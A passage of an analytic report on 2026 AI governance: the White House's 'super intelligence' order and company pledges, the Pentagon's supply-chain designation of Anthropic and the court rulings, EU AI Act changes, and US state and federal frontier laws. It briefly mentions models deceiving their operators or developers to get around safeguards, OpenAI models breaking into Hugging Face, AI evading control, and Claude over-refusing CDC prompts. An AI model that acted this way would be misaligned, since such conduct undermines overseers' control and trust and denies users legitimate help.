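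On 29 September, after a lunch with technology executives at the White House, Trump issued two easily confused documents, which Compton (2026) treated separately in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. One is an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and gives the new term the same legal meaning. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that Kratsios had 60 days to draft a definition of the new term for Congress and to advise on whether it should replace the one in the statute. A new statutory definition could eventually change which systems a law covers, but the order itself contains no safety measure.

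The other document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, contains the safety pledges. Six executives signed it: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Zuckerberg reportedly proposed the accord at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

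The companies made four commitments, and in December they attached dates to them:

| Commitment of September 2026 | Date set in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Technical controls, including checks on a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it does what its makers intend) | Publish a plan and timeline by 31 December; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal monitoring by staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking or entering systems they should not | Form the team by 31 December |
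| Independent audits | Hire an external auditor by 31 December |
| Review by an independent committee of the company's board | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

These commitments are broader than the June order because they cover alignment as well as hacking, and CNA's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) also listed biosecurity measures in the deal. The administration had earlier dismissed talk of safety as speculative, but it was now asking companies to check whether their models could act against their makers' intentions.

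There is no penalty for breaking the commitments. Trump called them "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* reports that he told reporters the document was "almost like a constitution" and that he had signed it as president, but his signature doesn't turn a company's pledge into law. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would catch people misusing AI. Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the federal agency best placed to act against a company that deceives the public about its promises.

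The signatories praised the accord but were cautious about it. Zuckerberg told reporters it was only a start. Amodei, who had been calling for developers to slow down, said how to deal with AI's "very real risks" was still under discussion. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, was unimpressed by self-regulation and told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

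The accord also leaves the competitive problem that Anthropic described in February largely unchanged. Six rivals have now made the same promises, which may reassure each of them a little. But none of the four commitments requires a company to delay a model it can't make safe, and a careful developer still can't force a careless one to keep its promises.

### The task force and the December deadlines

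Trump announced a task force in early October to coordinate the government's work on AI. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026) described a four-member team led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), the task force's purpose is to ensure that "America continues to lead the World" in AI, which is not primarily a safety goal.

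The task force nevertheless obtained the first deadlines, which the White House published on 3 December after a meeting with the six companies. The September accord had none. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

The content of the audits is also uncertain. If each company writes its own minimum standards, an auditor may only confirm that a lax company has followed lax rules. The December deadline for hiring an auditor also falls before the January deadline for having standards to audit. Still, public deadlines make a failure easier to see. From January 2027, a journalist or a member of Congress can ask each company who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative.

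### The testing centre and the White House

The government's own testing centre, which became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026, is an obvious body to check the companies' work, but it is in a weak position to do so. The June order does not mention it and gives its parent institute, NIST, only a consultative role.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the government hired one and fired him within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has been filling in since.

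In November *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, raised doubts about the centre's independence. Two former officials said the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect people still working there, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. According to the report, the centre had also stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking in August why its assessments of AI systems were no longer public.

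Independence matters because the White House has a stake in the results. It negotiated the accord with the companies, praised their self-policing and wants American AI to dominate the world market. If the centre found that a signatory's new model gave dangerous help with a biological weapon, publishing the finding would embarrass the company and the administration, and staff who report to the White House might soften it or keep it quiet. Critics quoted by the Associated Press feared this kind of interference. Publication would be the usual protection, since outside experts could then check the centre's conclusions against its evidence.

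However, some people told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and even OpenAI, whose models it tests, has asked policymakers to increase its funding. A tester with the president's attention may also get a dangerous model stopped more quickly than one that only publishes a report. But that advantage would last only as long as the president wanted to hear about dangers, and because the arrangement is informal, there would be no public record of when he stopped listening.

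### How much the correction depended on the danger being visible

The administration changed course quickly for a government. EO 14409 was signed sixteen months after the revocation of Biden's order, but only about two months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. A government hostile to safety measures can evidently change its mind when a danger becomes concrete, which is a reason not to assume that R(after), the risk following a reversal, stays high for a whole presidential term.

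The government still responded after the capability had appeared. On 9 June, a week after the signing and nearly two months before the testing framework was due, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). Safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, but they were Anthropic's own. If Biden's reporting duty had still been in force, and the training run was above its threshold, the government might have known about the model's abilities during training.

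It also helped that the danger first appeared at Anthropic, which tested the model, chose to publicise what it found and restricted access at some commercial cost. A less careful developer might have released the same model without testing it, and officials would then have learned of its abilities from the first attacks.

Governments can also learn about the danger of hacking late and often still contain it. Testers can demonstrate hacking safely, defenders can repair many of the flaws, and most individual attacks do limited damage. Biological dangers may come with no comparable warning, because the first public sign that a model can help create a pandemic pathogen might be an outbreak. An irreversible loss of control may also come without such warning, although incidents like the one at Hugging Face may provide some notice. The events of 2026 are therefore decent evidence that a hostile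 government will respond to dangers that first appear in small doses, but much weaker evidence that it will respond to dangers that don't.

The new measures (an executive order and a set of company pledges) are also no more durable than the ones Trump revoked. Trump still opposes a federal statute, and Congress is deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the legislative proposals in an earlier House report on AI.

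## The Pentagon and Anthropic: a government acting against a developer's limits

In 2026, while the White House was asking AI companies for safety commitments, the Pentagon was trying to shut Anthropic out of defence work because the company refused to drop two limits on the use of its models. This is the clearest American case of government hostility, because an indifferent government would have ignored the limits or bought from another company.

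### What each side wanted

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. By January 2026, the Pentagon's version had looser rules than the commercial one, allowing offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But the rules had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. These limits caused no trouble at first. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

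That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also argued that a promise to obey the law would not resolve its concerns about surveillance, because AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

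On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that these concerns were "understandable", but that no company would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. (Biden had used the same law to make developers report their safety tests.) The two threats were hard to reconcile, since together they implied that Anthropic was both a danger to the military and indispensable to it.

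Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation on social media. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the prohibited purposes. The dispute was therefore mostly about who had the right to decide how Claude could be used.

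### What the designation does to a company

A supply-chain-risk designation keeps a company's products out of sensitive government systems, whether the company sells them directly or through another contractor. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's briefing, called it the first ever applied to an American company. Hegseth relied on two different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts:

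| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Defence procurement provision dating from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |

Hegseth's announcement went well beyond either law. He declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, but government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a legal update for contractors, the Justice Department told the California court that defence contractors could still use Claude for their other work.

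By then customers had reacted to the broader threat. More than 100 businesses told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency. Anthropic estimated that full enforcement would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

### The ruling in California

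Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had given it no notice or chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the 2010 law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system, did not apply to Anthropic. She read the law as covering covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly.

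Much of her evidence about motive came from the government's own documents. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

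Lin also examined the technical basis for Michael's warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that a model does not change once it is running on Pentagon systems and that the company cannot access it there. The government did not dispute this evidence. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon tests before using.

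The government then relied on a narrower fear, that Anthropic would secretly train its own moral views into a future version of Claude. Lawfare described this as a concern about undisclosed guardrails. The concern has some basis, because nobody can fully inspect what a model has learned. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier here than any other company's model. That left officials' distrust of Anthropic, and Lin ruled that distrust based on the company's public statements could not justify the penalties. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other companies.

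### The appeals ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the beginning, refusing in April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military procurement during an active conflict.

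Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation in September. They found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its information systems was a security risk covered by the 2018 law, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They considered it Hegseth's job to balance the risks of a new technology, and held that he had stayed within the statute and the Constitution. Both judges had raised the unpredictability of a "black box" model at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin had given that point little weight because it applies to every company's models.

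Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. The Clearinghouse's summary says she argued that the company "did fall within" the definition, but this is evidently an error, since that was the majority's position. Bloomberg reported that at the May hearing she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice.

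The main remaining legal question is whether the government must show malice. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without requiring "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive.

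For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude under the 2018 law, but it cannot enforce the wider boycott Hegseth announced. Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling as well (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

### Should a supplier be able to limit the military?

One argument for the government is democratic control. Voters can remove a president, but they have no say over who runs a software company, and it is uncomfortable for a private firm to decide which lawful military operations may go ahead. Another argument is practical, since a commander has to know in advance that a tool will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports the administration, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses.

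Officials could cite a few incidents. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, though Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Michael also said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time whenever it needed an exception to one of the two limits. If his account is accurate, having to call would have been a serious drawback in a weapon system.

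These are good reasons to choose another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to make easier, but weaker reasons for a designation. The government argued that ending its own contracts would not keep Claude out of products supplied by other contractors. Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules already seemed to cover subcontractors, and that Michael had not raised the problem in his memo. After the September ruling, the technology trade group CCIA complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened the meaning of "supply chain risk" and left contractors less certain of their position.

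### The link to catastrophic risk

The two limits were not closely related to the most likely routes to catastrophe. Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons were not in dispute, and it had already agreed to offensive cyber operations. The limit on autonomous weapons was the more relevant of the two, because weapons that act without supervision could escalate a conflict by mistake, and a military that depends on them has already given up some human control. Mass surveillance is a grave political danger, and Amodei has warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism", but it does not in itself cause mass death or let AI systems escape control.

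The limits were also weak protection because they existed only in a contract, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon used Claude. If the Pentagon had no plans for either use, removing the limits would have changed nothing in the short term. In the formula, R(after) − R(kept) was therefore small for these limits.

The precedent could matter more. Suppose a developer's tests show that its model sometimes deceives its operators during long periods of unsupervised work, so the developer refuses to sell it for managing weapons. If the company publicly explains why, officials could cite the explanation as evidence that they can't trust it, much as Michael did. The company would then have a reason to keep quiet about the flaw, or to sell the model anyway.

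### Did it deter other developers?

Rivals seem to have accepted broader terms. In January Hegseth had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services, and he told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break, though the deal's terms are disputed. It reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

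This illustrates how little one developer's limit achieves when the customer can go to a less demanding rival, a competitive problem that Anthropic gave as a reason for dropping its promise to pause. It is not evidence that punishing Anthropic deterred the other companies, because by Hegseth's account they had no objections even before the punishment.

The evidence of deterrence is mostly testimony about fear. In a brief to the California court, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the measures would discourage professional debate among the people best placed to understand "catastrophic misuse". Trade associations reported that their members feared similar treatment. Customers' behaviour may be a better indicator. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely,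 although the designation does not require them to go that far. If many stop, a developer that sets limits could lose customers even where the government has not required them to leave.

None of this shows that another company has weakened a safeguard because of the designation. Anthropic kept both limits. Its new scaling policy, which no longer includes the promise to pause, took effect on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, but the company's stated reasons for the policy did not include the Pentagon's demands. But a company that decides not to set a limit is unlikely to announce it, so the lack of known cases is only weak reassurance.

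### Hostility towards some limits and not others

The same government kept working with Anthropic on safety. The company briefed senior officials on its Mythos model before giving anyone outside the company access. On 17 April, seven weeks after Trump's ban, Amodei had talks with senior White House officials that Anthropic called "productive and constructive". According to news reports, the National Security Agency had begun using the model. Four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, Amodei signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House.

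Lin took the contacts over Mythos as a sign that officials did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage its models. The contacts also suggest that the administration objected less to safeguards in general than to those that restricted the government itself. A model's refusal to help a member of the public make a pathogen does not restrict the Pentagon. But if a developer refused to supply a model for military work that it considered unsafe, the government would resist as it did with Anthropic's two limits, and the developer could not count on a regulator's support.

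## Statutes under pressure: the EU AI Act and US state laws

In 2025 and 2026, governments and companies tried to delay, weaken or override the main laws on frontier AI in the European Union, California and New York. Most of the duties aimed at preventing catastrophe have survived, unlike the reporting duty in Biden's executive order. The rules that opponents delayed or diluted mostly covered discrimination, privacy and consumer protection. But New York dropped its strictest safety duty before its law took effect, and the remaining laws require fairly little of developers.

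### The EU's duties on the most capable models

The EU's AI Act, which applies directly in every member state, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it regulates AI systems by their use, for example in sorting job applications. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing on the law's timetable, legislators added this chapter to the original 2021 proposal during negotiations.

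Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Models with "systemic risk" carry further duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the main threshold in Biden's order. Its provider must:

- notify the European Commission, the EU's executive
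- test the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and cyberattack

The risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to a Commission statement reported in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 adds chemical and biological weapons to these risks and explains how to comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused.

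These duties go further than the reporting that Biden's order required. They have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Providers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the enforcement powers as among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can demand documents, commission independent evaluations with access to source code, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover.

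### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU rules on data protection, cookies, data sharing and AI. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission said the package would save €5 billion by 2029.

The Commission wanted to postpone the AI Act's rules on "high-risk" systems until technical standards were ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. The European Parliament and the member states' governments turned those deadlines into fixed dates. They also kept weaker versions of two duties that the Commission had wanted to lift from companies: training staff to understand AI, and registering systems that fall in a high-risk field but that their provider considers harmless.

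The European Parliament approved the AI part of the package on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

| Part of the AI Act | Main harm it addresses | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
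|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk duties | Catastrophe, among others | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Power to fine model providers | Same | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | Discrimination and unfair treatment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Injury to users | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
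| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or of children | Sexual abuse | None | 2 December 2026 |

The regulation did not amend the articles on systemic risk. It made only one change, a procedural one, to the chapter on general-purpose models. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code of practice is adequate, and can no longer approve a code by a formal legal act. The regulation also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For those systems, the Office can now inspect business premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

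*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the changes, is almost right in stating that nothing already in force was rolled back. The exception is the duty to train staff, which had applied since February 2025. Companies previously had to ensure that their employees understood AI, and now they only have to "support" that understanding.

The delay to the high-risk rules is also longer than it looks. A system already on the market when those rules begin to apply does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in October 2027 could therefore go on selling it for years without complying. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.)

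Little of this affects catastrophic risk, because the risks from a model that helps someone make a pathogen or that escapes its developer's control fall under the chapter that the Omnibus barely changed. The main exception is AI that helps keep critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supplies, running safely. This AI is on the high-risk list, so the rules for it now start 16 months later, and a failure in that infrastructure could hurt many people.

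The Commission had already announced in February 2025, the same week as Vance's speech in Paris, that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have helped people harmed by AI to sue, by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. It never became law, so its withdrawal removed no existing protection. Liability also deters catastrophes less than it deters ordinary harms, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth.

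### Simplification or retreat?

The best argument for the delay is that the standards did not exist. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to write detailed technical standards for meeting the high-risk rules. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026. Many member states had not set up their supervisory authorities either. If the rules had applied on time, companies would have paid to comply with requirements that were still imprecise, often with no regulator to check the result.

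Some critics think the Omnibus did too little to ease the Act's requirements. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and only gave Brussels more time.

Opponents of the delay can point out that it penalises companies that prepared early, and that people turned down for a job or a loan by a faulty system will wait longer for the Act's protection. The delay also gives anyone who wants deeper cuts until December 2027 to win them. A second round could reach the systemic-risk duties, although missing standards would be a weaker argument for changing those, because providers already have a code of practice to follow. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies against treating the first round as a broad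 pause on regulation.

### Enforcement in Brussels

Weak enforcement is a more immediate threat to the systemic-risk duties than repeal. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Earlier in the year, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. The Omnibus entitles the office to adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", which leaves the amount to future budgets.

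The Commission also prefers persuasion. Its help desk describes technical discussions with providers as the "first tool of choice", and says that one important thing would stay the same in August 2026. There is a case for this approach, since most of the relevant providers have signed the code and a small office learns more from companies that cooperate, but it works badly if a company conceals a problem.

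OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of their role from a company blog post, and he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The European Commission has since sent selected frontier developers requests for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, which Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices* called the first reported use of its new powers. The Commission did not name the recipients. A fine or an order to change a model would be much better evidence that the Act's duties can withstand pressure from the companies or from Washington.

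### What California and New York require

In the United States, the states legislated first. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
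|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have revenue above $500 million a year | Much the same |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Much the same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
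| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Both laws address catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. The definition covers models that give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade their developer's or user's control. Large developers must explain how they test for and address these risks, including from models they use only internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

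SB 53 lets California's attorney general enforce safety policies that were previously voluntary. But each company writes its own policy and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause almost eight weeks after the law took effect, and nothing in the law prohibited the change.

The bill that New York's legislature originally passed in June 2025 was stronger. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. The deal with Hochul removed the prohibition and cut the fines by 90%. This weakened a catastrophe-related duty more seriously than any other change to these laws, and it happened without a repeal or a change of government.

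The remaining laws are close to an international norm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of American and foreign laws, found four recurring measures: a safety framework, its publication, assessment of dangerous capabilities, and steps to reduce the risk. A developer that does this work to comply with EU law can reuse much of it in California, which lowers the cost of compliance and perhaps also the incentive to fight any one law.

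### Attempts to override the states

Federal law takes precedence over state law, so Congress can pre-empt state AI rules by statute. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them. Many Republican governors and attorneys general objected, as did Democrats, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, but failed.

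Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025. The order could not repeal state laws, so it relied on lawsuits and funding conditions. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, for instance as unconstitutional burdens on commerce between states. It also directed the Commerce Department to list the most onerous laws. States with laws on the list could lose part of their funding under a federal broadband programme, and other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.

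The main example in Trump's order was a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, which he said might force models to give false answers. The order could also affect safety frameworks, though they were not its obvious target. It directed the Commerce Department to look for laws that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment, and SB 53 is largely a disclosure law.

The early court cases concerned other statutes. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argued that the law compelled speech and exposed trade secrets, but a federal judge refused to block it in March 2026. In April, xAI sued Colorado over its AI law, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Colorado's legislature replaced the law with a narrower one in May. The lawsuit may have hastened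 that decision, but the state had already postponed the law and tried to soften it before Trump's order.

The California case is more relevant to catastrophic risk. If a higher court held that a state cannot make developers describe their training data, developers could use the same argument against having to publish their safety frameworks. SB 53's requirement to report incidents confidentially would be easier to defend, because those reports go to the state and not to the public.

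### The federal bills of 2026

Since the moratorium failed, the main proposals in Congress have offered federal safety rules in exchange for pre-emption. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, while states could still regulate how people use them.

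The draft treated state laws differently according to their subject. A document from Trahan's office, quoted in ArcaMax's version of the story, said the bill would pre-empt California's training-data law and part of its law on watermarking AI-made content. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which passed its law in 2026, would be "federalized", and state attorneys general could still enforce the resulting standards. The bill itself did not distinguish between federalising a law and pre-empting it.

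The draft's provisions would have added to the states' protections. The Institute for Law & AI compared its transparency and incident-reporting rules to those of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The institute noted that the draft also provided for independent auditors and $100 million a year for the federal testing centre, ten times the centre's current budget. But a safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described opposition from industry, civil society and labour.

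Obernolte's next bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dealt only with frontier AI. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which SB 53 leaves largely to the companies. Developers would have to report incidents such as a loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards.

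A Senate draft in September went further. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would not only override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. By early December Congress had passed none of these bills, so the state laws remained in place.

### One national rule or several laws

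Supporters of a national rule argue that a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so fifty sets of requirements would add cost without adding much safety. Large states can also end up setting policy for people who have no vote there. A better argument for catastrophic risk is that the federal government has the intelligence agencies and classified knowledge about weapons needed to judge whether a model is dangerous. California's emergency services office, which receives reports under SB 53, has neither. OpenAI has proposed building the national rule out of the state laws, an approach it calls "reverse federalism" (discussed by Khan, 2026, of the Institute for Security and Technology).

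Defenders of the state laws reply that Congress has discussed national rules for years without passing them, while states have passed their own laws. Pre-emption without a replacement, as in the 2025 moratorium, would remove the duties those laws impose. Even a good replacement would make future reversals easier, because a single federal decision could then undo it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that California, New York and the EU each had a 20% chance of repealing their frontier duties over some period, and that the three decisions were independent. The chance of losing all three sets of duties would be just under 1%. If one federal law with the same 20% chance of repeal replaced the two state laws, the chance of losing both remaining laws would be 4%. The real decisions are not independent, since a lobbying campaign or a shift in opinion can affect all of them. A federal law might also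 reduce catastrophic risk much more while it lasted, which could justify the higher chance of losing all the duties.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would appoint the official who writes the rules and licenses the auditors, so a hostile administration could weaken the system by choosing someone who did neither. The June draft would have partly addressed this by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal standards, because they would not need the administration's permission to bring a case.

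## Summit declarations and US-China talks: promises without legal force

Nobody can sue or fine a government for breaking a promise it made at an AI summit. Apart from the Council of Europe's convention, which is not yet in force, the main international commitments on AI since 2023 have all been promises of this sort. A government can drop one without any formal procedure by declining to sign the next text, staying away from meetings, or signing a new text on another subject.

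### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have held four large AI summits since late 2023. Over that period the number of signatories tripled, and catastrophic risk almost disappeared from the main texts.

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | US, UK and China | On catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | All three | Recognition of the danger, and a promise to study it together |
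| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | US and UK | A plan to define thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | China only | Nothing specific |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | All three | Nothing specific |

In the declaration made at Bletchley Park, in England, the United States and China both accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They promised little beyond cooperating to identify the risks. Announcements made around the declaration had more useful results. The UK and the US set up their testing institutes, and the participating governments commissioned a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report.

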